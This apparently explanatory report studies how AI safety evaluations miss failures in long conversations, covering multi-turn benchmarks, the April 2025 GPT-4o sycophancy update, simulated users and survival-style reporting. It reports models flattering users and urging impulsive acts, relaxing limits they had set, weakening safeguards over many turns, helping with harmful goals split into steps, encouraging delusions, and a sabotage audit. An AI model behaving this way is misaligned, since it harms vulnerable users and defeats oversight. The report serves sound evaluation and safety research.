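A short test that gives the wrong failure rate could still help a developer choose the safer of two models, provided that longer tests would rank them the same way. Wang, Liu and colleagues give some evidence on this in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026). Their September benchmark has 715 single-turn items and 100 scripted conversations of four turns each, all in Chinese and all about risks to teenagers. A language model scored the replies of 13 openly available models from −2, for clearly helping with something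 dangerous, to +2, for being safe and helpful.

In one of the four-turn scripts, a teenager worries about slipping down a streamer's ranking of fans. At turn 3, the teenager admits to borrowing money from a classmate and secretly taking some from the family. In the last message, the teenager says only that the stream starts again tonight and that they still want to send more gifts. A model given only this message would miss most of the danger.

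The rank correlation between the two parts of the benchmark was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Several models changed places:

| Model | Single-turn rank | Four-turn rank | Single-turn replies scored below zero | Four-turn conversations scored below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1 | 3 (tied) | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3 | 8 | 22.1% | 53.0% |
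| GLM-4-32B | 6 | 1 | 35.5% | 13.0% |

The 0.73 correlation depends heavily on the weakest models. The same four models took the last four places in both parts. Among the other nine, the rank correlation calculated from the published averages is only about 0.20. Nine models are too few for a precise figure, and correlations usually shrink when the weakest performers are left out. Still, a developer is more likely to choose among good models than between a good one and a bad one, and the single-turn order was a poor guide among the nine better models.

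This does not show that extra turns made the models less safe. The two parts contain different items, and four of the 13 models had higher average scores in the four-turn part. The automatic judge gave the lower score in 38 of its 40 disagreements with the one human who checked its work. The four-turn conversations are also still short.

The most difficult scripts are relevant to longer conversations, though. In these scripts, the user builds a relationship with the model over several turns and then appeals to loyalty or secrecy, much as Roose asked Bing to continue "as a friend". The models scored below zero in 70% of these conversations. Even GLM-4-32B, the best model in the four-turn part, scored below zero in six out of ten.

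*DistressBench* has the same problem because its single-turn and multi-turn tasks are different. Models scored 0.742 on the single-turn tasks and 0.685 on the multi-turn ones, but the multi-turn tasks may be harder or have stricter criteria. *TurnWise* (2026) deals with this by comparing a model's reply in a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single prompt. If graders prefer the conversational reply less than half the time, the conversation has made the model worse at a task it could otherwise do. *TurnWise* concludes that multi-turn ability is distinct from single-turn ability and needs its own test.

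Short tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), users made harmless requests that sounded suspicious, then explained what they wanted over several turns. The models became more useful after the explanation, while their safety scores stayed stable. A single-turn test would have recorded only the unhelpful first reply and overstated the conflict between safety and usefulness.

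In Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, single-turn and multi-turn tests pointed to different faults. In the multi-turn tests, another model played a user who gradually steered the conversation towards something harmful. Overall, Fable 5.1 did about as well in these as Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model that had beaten it by more than two percentage points on the single-turn test. But it did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, none of which Anthropic had named as a main source of its lower single-turn score. Reviewers who read the conversations also noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A single-turn test cannot find that fault, because it takes at least two replies to appear.

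### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known testing failure involved a fault that the company did not test for. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them to please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

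The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. The offline evaluations, which use prepared datasets instead of live users, "generally looked good", including the ones for behaviour. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

The company's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, were less happy. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test to check their impression. The company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not yet made this work part of the process.

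OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

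In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In its second account, it added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes give better ratings to more agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

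OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block its release. Testers' impressions of such problems could justify blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models before release.

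### Flattery or length

OpenAI's own accounts mostly support the view that it failed to test for flattery and that longer conversations had nothing to do with it. OpenAI does not blame long conversations in either account, and none of the changes it promised is a test of longer ones. A single-turn test might well have caught the problem. The tester could send the model a bad business plan, ask for an opinion, and compare its praise with the previous version's. A 50-turn test would have missed the flattery if the grader looked only for dangerous instructions.

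The A/B tests involved real users who could talk for as long as they liked, so they weren't limited to short exchanges either. But a thumbs-up records only what someone thinks of a reply on reading it, and flattery is pleasant to read. If the flattery leads the person to quit a job a week later, the rating stays the same. To detect that kind of harm, a developer would have to follow people over days or weeks, whether they had one long conversation or many short ones.

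The GPT-4o case is therefore strong evidence that a model can score well despite a fault that nobody measured, but it is weak evidence about conversation length. Later in 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, which is a different problem that does depend on length.

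## How behaviour changes as a conversation grows

A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a short one, so long conversations would contain more failures even if the model behaved the same way throughout. To show that a model gets worse as a conversation grows, a developer needs evidence that late replies are more likely to fail than early ones.

### More turns, more chances to fail

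If each reply fails with the same probability *p*, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Failure rate per reply | 5 turns | 20 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |

If every reply, from the first to the hundredth, has a 0.1% chance of failing, a 100-turn conversation is about 19 times as likely to contain a failure as a five-turn one. So a developer can't tell whether length affects the model just from finding that most long conversations contain a failure and most short ones don't.

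The share of conversations with a failure can't show whether the per-turn failure rate, the probability that a given reply is a failure, rises as a conversation grows. In a 100-turn conversation, a rate of 0.1% for the first 50 turns and 0.3% for the next 50 gives an 18.1% chance of at least one failure, and so does a steady rate of 0.2%. To tell the two apart, the developer has to measure the rate separately for early and late turns.

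### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The best-known evidence that models do worse in conversation comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing single-turn tests and split each one into pieces. In one instruction, the user asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, given how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he's ready for the snowball fight, then adds the numbers in later messages. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

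The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, ran each instruction ten times in each format, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower in the split conversations than when the model got the original instruction in one message. Models that received all the pieces together as a bulleted list kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

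The researchers ran each instruction ten times so they could divide the loss into two parts. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th percentile score on an instruction, which is roughly how well it does on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. In the split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, but their scores on good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

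In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested two models. Both became much less reliable with only two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. The loss seems to come from spreading a task over more than one turn, so these results do not show that models get steadily worse with length.

Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating the effect of the earlier conversation. In some split conversations, the simulated user ended by repeating every piece in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9% when it received the same list in a fresh session. Both times, a single message contained all the information, so the 14-point gap probably comes from the earlier conversation.

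### Newer models and users who change their minds

All 15 of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, reports tests of newer ones. In the test conversations, the user adds details, changes earlier ones, and switches from one task to a related one. The researchers built each conversation backwards from an existing test question, so the last turn always asks for something with a known correct answer. The full version has seven turns, with two of each kind of change.

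| Task | GPT 5.5, one message | GPT 5.5, seven turns | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one message | Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 80.5% | 98.0% | 82.0% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Web research | 65.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| Fixing software | 86.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 84.0% |

The losses vary widely. DeepSeek V3.2 lost nothing on software, while GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero. GPT 5.1 often used up the 100 tool calls it was allowed per turn, so its score of zero partly reflects that limit.

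Scores varied with what the user did, even when the number of turns stayed the same. In three-turn conversations, GPT 5.5 scored 96% on arithmetic when the user only added details, 97% when the user only changed details, and 87.5% when the user switched tasks.

Models from 2026 also lose accuracy when instructions are split across turns, as in the original study. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks adapted from that study. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the whole task was in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several turns. Part of that gap may come from the test, because five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 split database tasks. Such close agreement between different models suggests that something in those tasks limits the score.

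### Safety in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most*, a post of 26 August 2025 about people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

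OpenAI's post is good evidence that the problem exists, because the company can see its own traffic and had little reason to invent the problem. But the post contains no failure rates and no estimate of how long a conversation has to be before the problem appears. It also does not separate the effect of length from the effect of repeated talk about suicide.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how often models gave unsafe replies in conversations much longer than most tests use. They gave three openly available models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the harmful goal, and an automatic classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

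| Reply | Share of replies labelled safe, lowest to highest across models and requests |
|---|---|
| 1st | 85% to 100% |
| 6th | 38% to 61% |
| 51st | 15% to 44% |

The study gives the last two points as depths 11 and 101, but it counts each message separately. For the first six replies, the researchers generated two versions of every message and followed every branch. For longer conversations, they sampled 2,500 per model and request.

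These are rates per reply, so having more chances to fail cannot explain the decline. Models failing to recover after giving in could be part of the reason. If a model had a constant 10% chance per turn of giving in permanently, 53% of its sixth replies would be safe, which is close to what Salmani and Lewis found, but fewer than 1% of its 51st replies would be. The actual figure was 15% to 44%, so some conversations must have returned to safe replies, or the model must have been much less likely to give in during some conversations than others.

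The study used two requests and one automatic judge, so it cannot show how common such a decline is. Nearly all real users also behave differently from its simulated user. Salmani and Lewis caution that they have not shown that length causes the decline, because the user's pressure and the model's earlier replies also build up as the number of turns grows.

A user can also get a model to help with a harmful goal in a few turns by dividing it into steps. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) used 132 scenarios to compare the same harmful goals presented in one message and spread over about four steps. Splitting the goals raised the harm score from 0% to 14% for GPT-5-mini, from 1% to 42% for Qwen3-4B, and from 10% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B.

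This is strong evidence that a single-turn test can miss a risk, but weaker evidence that a model deteriorates as a conversation grows. A single step can look much less harmful than the whole plan, so a model could help with all four steps even if it judged every message exactly as it would in a fresh session.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench*, a test of medical ethics in Japanese, by writing adversarial conversations around 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. They ran 2,345 three-turn conversations on each of 22 models, and two other models scored every reply from 1 to 10 for safety. The median score fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third.

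The requests become more harmful over those three turns: the first is typically an innocent question, which a model can answer safely, and the last is openly harmful. Some of the fall from 9.5 to 5.5 would therefore appear even if each request started a new session. Liu and colleagues could measure how much by sending the third request alone.

Some models barely declined, so the drop is not inevitable, at least over three turns. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9, but several models specialised for medicine had dropped below 4 by the third turn.

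### Why later replies might be worse

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate in the same conversation.

Laban and colleagues found that models often attempt a full answer too early, guessing at missing details. When those details arrive, the models tend to extend the earlier answer rather than start again. In the snowball problem, a model that had assumed no melting might keep part of that calculation after learning that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

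*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to models misunderstanding what the user wants rather than becoming less capable. Adding a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions significantly reduced the loss. Tack and colleagues found that misunderstanding is only part of the problem. When they restated the user's current request in full at every turn, GPT 5.5's score on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single message. The earlier conversation seemed to interfere even when the request was clear.

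Chen and colleagues found traces of that interference in the wrong answers. In some conversations, the user proposed a change and then rejected it. When models failed tasks that they had solved without the proposal, 59.6% of their wrong answers contained the rejected content.

**Imitation of the model's own replies.** A mistake stays in the context, so it can make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this on long sequences of simple steps. Performance improved significantly when the researchers kept only the most recent turns, which removed most of the model's past errors from the context. The task did not depend on the older turns, but in an ordinary conversation, removing them might discard something the user still needs.

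*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also reports, from the same research, that past errors caused new ones in both large and small models, but that this effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Reasoning may not help in other conversations. Laban and colleagues tested two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and both did about as badly as the other models when instructions came in pieces.

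In February 2023, Microsoft explained Bing's behaviour as imitation of the user's tone. Roose's transcript supports this explanation, but the newer studies test it less directly. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, the simulated user's messages generally became less overtly harmful while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If the assistant had only been copying the latest message, its replies should have improved. It may have been responding to older messages or to its own earlier replies. The classifier may also have missed harmful requests that the user had learned to phrase indirectly.

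A developer's instructions make up a smaller share of the context as a conversation grows. If the instructions are 1,000 words long and each turn adds 300 words, they make up about 3% of the context after 100 turns. They may lose influence as a result, but not necessarily, since a model can give more weight to some parts of the text than to others. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama 2 70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. Either the instructions' fading influence or imitation could explain that change.

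If instructions do fade, repeating them near the end should help. Laban and colleagues tried this by repeating all the user's earlier requirements at every turn. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 90.9% it reached when the same requirements were listed in a fresh session. An equivalent test for safety would repeat the developer's instructions just before the final request.

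**Drift from the trained character.** A model trained to behave as a helpful assistant may gradually stop behaving like one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for this drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers found a direction in these numbers that indicates how assistant-like the model is. They then tracked the model's position along that direction through 100 conversations in each of four areas, with Qwen 3 32B as the assistant and GPT-5 as the user. The model drifted only slightly in conversations about coding or writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness.

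Roose's questions about the Bing chatbot's hidden wishes and feelings combined those last two subjects. The resemblance is suggestive, but Bing ran on a different model, and internal drift in Qwen is not the same as a harmful reply. Still, the result shows that a topic can greatly affect drift even when no one is trying to break the model's safeguards.

### Length, content and the people who talk for hours

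Real logs mix the effects of length and content with the effect of people choosing how long to talk. Those who talk for hours may ask for different things from the start.

The failure rate in logs can rise with turn number even if the model doesn't get worse as any conversation grows. Suppose 95 of every 100 conversations are about recipes and have two turns, with a failure rate of 0.1% per reply. The other five are about a personal crisis and have 50 turns, with a failure rate of 1% per reply. Both rates stay constant throughout the conversation. Across all 100 conversations, 0.145% of first replies are failures. From the third turn on, only the crisis conversations remain, so the rate is 1%, almost seven times as high.

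A developer can compare first replies to check whether the difference in failures between short and long conversations comes partly from who is talking and what they ask. If the conversations that later become long already have more failures at turn 1, at least part of the difference does. The comparison is imperfect because a bad first reply can drive someone away and a flattering one can keep them talking.

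A controlled experiment removes this problem because the tester decides what comes before each request. It would put the same final request in three places:

- in a fresh session, with no earlier conversation;
- after a long neutral conversation, such as one about shopping and travel;
- after a relevant conversation of equal length, such as one in which the user has grown steadily more distressed.

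The request has to make sense on its own, or the first condition would be unfair. The tester would repeat each condition many times and use several lengths. If the failure rates were 2%, 3% and 9%, length alone would have added one percentage point and the content another six. A fourth condition could keep the user's side of the relevant conversation but replace the model's worst replies with good ones, which would show how much of the effect comes from the model's earlier replies. Creating realistic histories for such a test is a separate problem.

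Chen and colleagues ran the study closest to this design, but they measured accuracy rather than safety. They started from a split task and added as many as four blocks of two user messages each. In a neutral version, the added messages asked for clarification without changing the task, while in the other version the user repeatedly proposed changes and then rejected them. With four blocks, accuracy averaged over four models fell by 8.1 percentage points in the neutral version and 20.8 in the other. Both versions added the same number of messages, so the difference of nearly 13 points comes from their content.

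The 8.1 points may overstate the effect of length, because the clarifying questions were about the task itself. In the main experiment, one neutral block lowered accuracy by 4.4 points across eight models, and about two-thirds of that loss came from the coding tasks. In those tasks, the questions were about the required name of a function, and a program with the wrong name counted as a failure. Average accuracy on the database tasks did not change. A conversation about something unrelated would be a better test of length.

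In the safety study *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), one researcher talked with GPT-5 while playing a fictional user who came to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The conversation ran to 116 turns by the study's count. Five models then answered the same test prompts with none of this conversation as context, with its first 50 turns, or with all of it, and human raters scored the replies.

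Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as a delusional conversation history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly, and often used the relationship built up in the conversation to help the user accept a correction. A longer history gave these two models more evidence that something was wrong. The study used only one delusional history and no neutral one, so it does not isolate the effect of length, but it is strong evidence against the idea that every model gets less safe as a conversation grows.

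*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Models wrote new replies to the users' original messages, first with up to 20 messages of the conversation as context and then with more of the earlier messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the shorter context and 41.1% of the time with 350 additional earlier messages. The 41.1% figure can include only messages with that much conversation before them, so it may reflect a different mix of users and moments.

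Moore and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the amount of earlier text from the effect of how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour. With that frequency held constant, another 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour in GPT-5.4 by about 4 percentage points and reduced its efforts to discourage harm by about the same amount. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on actively helping with harm. The two changes suggest that the original chatbot's bad replies do not fully explain how behaviour shifts in longer conversations. But the extra messages also contained the user's beliefs and distress, so the researchers could not say what 100 neutral messages would have done.

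*Lost in Delusion* (2026) pairs simulated conversations in which a distressed user has delusions with matched ones in which the user is distressed but not delusional. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B treated self-harm as a risk in the conversation without delusions, but as meaningful in the delusional one. This design isolates the effect of the delusions, but it does not measure the effect of length.

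None of these safety studies tests the same request after a long, unrelated conversation, so they don't show how much length alone weakens a model's safeguards. A developer would need to know this before setting a limit on conversation length.

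## Building tests of long conversations

A developer who wants to test long conversations has to take six steps:

1. Choose how long the conversations should run, using data on real use.
2. Choose the situations they cover.
3. Produce the user's side.
4. Run the conversations on a system set up like the real product.
5. Grade them.
6. Report when the failures happened as well as how many there were.

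Producing the user's side is the hardest step.

### Lengths, situations and setup

A test whose conversation lengths match real traffic would contain hardly any long conversations. In the invented sample of 1,000 conversations used earlier, 1% reached 100 turns, so a test of 100 conversations would include about one that long. The developer has to include more long conversations, then weight the results by how common each length is in real traffic. Suppose a test has 50 short conversations and 50 of 100 turns, and the model fails in 2% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones. It fails in 16% of the test conversations, but if only 1% of real conversations are long, its estimated failure rate in real traffic is about 2.3%.

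That estimate also assumes that the test situations are typical, but developers usually pick ones where they expect trouble. Some long conversations should be ordinary ones for comparison, such as 60 turns of data analysis. For the difficult ones, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a testing tool, recommends drawing on real incidents. It also describes making scenarios more believable by using specific names and places, and by having the chance to misbehave come up later and less obviously.

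Tests should run the model with the product's own instructions, filters and memory, and with compaction if the product uses it. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on Claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. A test without those instructions would make the product look less safe than it is. If the product sends the model a summary of the conversation, a test that sends the full history could make the product look safer or less safe than it is.

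### Fixed scripts

The cheapest way to produce the user's side of a conversation is to write all the messages in advance. Every model then gets the same messages, so these scripts are good for checking whether a new version is worse than the last.

*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) used 112 scripts of 20 turns each, 62 of them about a mental health crisis. Each script was a message that someone had written about their mental health, sent to the model one sentence at a time. If the model asks at turn 3 whether the person is safe, turn 4 is still the next sentence of the original message. The test therefore can't show how the model would respond to an answer to its question, or to a user whom its earlier replies had made more agitated.

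This is a serious weakness in a test of long conversations, because the user and the model may push each other further at every turn. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises pre-written messages for producing unnatural, shallow conversations. Chia and colleagues themselves note that a real harmful conversation may build up over months.

### Simulated users

A simulated user can react to each reply, and a developer can run thousands of such conversations overnight. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) lists two further advantages: less need for sensitive data from real users and less need for expensive A/B tests.

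Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of whether simulated users behave enough like people, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles customer service requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people and 31 simulated users play the customer on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, and compared the two groups.

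The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Simulated customers tended to give all the necessary details at once and seldom expressed anger when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

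Instructing the simulated user to be brief and difficult has not worked well so far. Zhou and colleagues scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 for their resemblance to people. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Its behavior became more human in some ways and less in others.

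*AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar problem in conversational search. Simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Even after several attempts to fix this with better prompts, a classifier shown one real and one simulated session could pick out the simulated one at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Simulated users can take as many turns as real users and still behave differently. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave seven simulated users the same tasks as people in 1,000 real conversations. Real users averaged 7.01 turns and 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2, playing a detailed character, also averaged 7.01 turns but wrote 2,102 words. The simulated users generally gave more praise and revealed more about themselves than real users did. A model trained on real users' messages came closest to real behaviour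 overall, but was still poor at deciding when to stop. The researchers kept every simulated conversation going until turn 4 and ended any that reached turn 10, so the averages partly reflect those limits.

Simulated users make some tasks easier, but not all. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted τ-bench's shopping tasks by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had failed all five attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the first gap may be chance, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row can succeed on the sixth attempt even with the same simulated customer. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap.

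The choice of simulator also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A simulator may represent some people better than others. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the latter group.

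All of these comparisons involve search, customer service or other practical tasks. Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended social conversations, and they call for tests of longer interactions. Still, the habits they found would be a problem in a safety test. A simulated user that thanks the model for every correction is unlikely to spend 50 turns insisting on a delusion, so the test would make the model look safer than it is. A simulated user that never stops pursuing a harmful goal, like the one in Salmani and Lewis's study, would make the model look less safe than it is, since few real users are so persistent.

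Some models may also refuse to play a malicious user or drop the role partway through. When Guo and colleagues developed a safety monitor, they trained a separate model to play the malicious user.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If people and simulators rank the models differently, the developer should not rely on the simulated ranking. The developer should also keep the human conversations used to improve a simulator separate from those used to check it. Otherwise, the simulator may pass the check only because it has learned to imitate those conversations.

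### Human testers and real transcripts

Testing long conversations with people takes a lot of time. Roose's 61-turn conversation took two hours, so 100 such conversations would take about 200 hours, and the testers would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model. But people can pursue something odd that nobody thought to include in a test, and they can notice problems that no grader checks for, as OpenAI's testers did when GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off.

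Human testing leaves out some of the users who matter most, because a developer cannot ethically put vulnerable people through a conversation that might harm them. Testers can pretend to be in a crisis, but they know it isn't real and can stop at the end of the session, while someone who has come to rely on a chatbot may return to it every night for weeks. A small group of testers will also talk in a limited number of ways.

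Real transcripts can fill some of these gaps. The developer can have the new model write the next reply in a long real conversation, as Moore and colleagues did. Each test then needs only one new reply, however long the conversation is. The main difficulties are getting access to such conversations and protecting the privacy of the people in them.

The history also contains another model's replies. If the old model spent 80 turns encouraging a delusion, the new one has to deal with a situation it might never have created. It might also copy the old model's bad replies and do worse than it would have in its own conversation. A single new reply cannot show whether the model would recover or get worse over the next ten turns. *SimulatorArena* makes the same general criticism of older tests that graded one reply to a fixed history. A developer can reduce this problem by having a simulated user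 continue from the end of the real transcript, though that brings back the weaknesses of simulation.

Scripts are most useful for comparing versions of an assistant, simulated users for searching many situations, people for finding unexpected behavior, and real transcripts for testing replies after a realistic history.

### Grading replies and whole conversations

Grading only the last reply takes little work, and it suits a specific question, such as whether the model still recommends a crisis line at turn 80. But it misses a dangerous reply at turn 40 if the reply at turn 80 is safe.

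Grading every reply shows where a failure happened, but it can miss one that develops gradually. Suppose a user has a home-made theory of physics. At turn 5 the model calls it imaginative, and at turn 20 it says the idea deserves more work. At turn 40 it suggests that experts may have overlooked something, and at turn 60 it helps the user draft a resignation letter so they can work on the theory full time. A grader who sees only the latest message and reply may pass all four, even the last, because the user asked for a letter and the model wrote a good one.

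The grader can catch the slide by comparing the reply at turn 60 with the one at turn 5, or with the same model's reply about the theory in a fresh session. The grader can instead grade the whole conversation at once, which also reveals contradictions. For example, reviewers noticed Claude Fable 5.1 relaxing a limit it had set earlier.

A single grade for the whole conversation does not show when the trouble began, and it can hide one bad reply among 99 good ones. The grader is usually a language model too, and may also have trouble with long texts. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did by 18% of the rating scale, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

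Fixed grading rules can also miss what matters to users. τ-bench counts a conversation as a success if the database ends up in the right state. People judged 33% of those successes to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of the failures to be successes.

Human graders disagree as well. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians in *DistressBench* hardly agreed at all on individual turns. A developer who grades every reply therefore needs specific criteria, and should check that two people applying them reach the same result.

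A reasonable compromise is to have a model grade every reply with the earlier conversation in view, have it grade the whole conversation separately, and then have people read some of the transcripts. When Anthropic tested its own audit process on three models it had set up to commit sabotage, the automated auditor identified only one. A person found the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

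### Reporting the turn of first failure

Many tests report only the share of conversations that contain a failure. A developer who also records the turn of the first failure can work out how many conversations have had no failure by each turn. A person should confirm each first failure before it counts, because a grader's false alarms add up over a long conversation.

Some conversations end early without a failure. The simulated user may stop once its request appears to be met, or a human tester may run out of time. Suppose a developer plans 100 conversations of up to 50 turns. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that conversations ending early without a failure all end just after turn 10 or turn 30.

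| Turns | Still running at the start | First failures | Stopped early without failure | Estimated share free of failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 4 | 36 | 96.0% |
| 11–30 | 60 | 6 | 24 | 86.4% |
| 31–50 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 69.1% |

Of the 100 conversations, 16 failed, 24 reached turn 50 without a failure, and 60 ended before turn 50 without one, 36 of them before turn 11. Nobody knows what the model would have done later in those 60 conversations. Counting them as passes gives a pass rate of 84%, which makes the model look safer simply because the conversations were short.

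Leaving out the 60 conversations that ended early without failing is also wrong, because it discards their good replies but keeps every failure. Of the other 40 conversations, which either failed or reached turn 50, 16 failed. The resulting rate of 40% overstates the risk.

The better method uses each conversation for as long as it lasted. Of the 100 that started, 96% got through the first ten turns without a failure. Of the 60 that continued, 54 (90%) got through turn 30, and of the 30 that continued from there, 24 (80%) got through turn 50. The estimated chance of getting through all 50 turns is 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 69.1%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 31%. This is almost twice the 16% that the developer would get by counting early endings as passes.

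Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier method, and medical researchers use it when patients leave a trial early. If *n* conversations are still running at a given turn and *d* of them fail there for the first time, the developer multiplies the previous share by 1 − *d*/*n*.

The method assumes that the conversations that ended early would have failed at the same rate as those that continued. That may be false. A user who gets a good answer may leave, while one who is slipping into a delusion keeps talking. Another user may leave because the replies are becoming strange, just before an outright failure. Without the assumption, the developer can conclude only that between 16% and 76% of the 100 conversations would have failed by turn 50, depending on how many of the 60 that ended early would have failed. The developer should therefore report how many conversations ended early and why.

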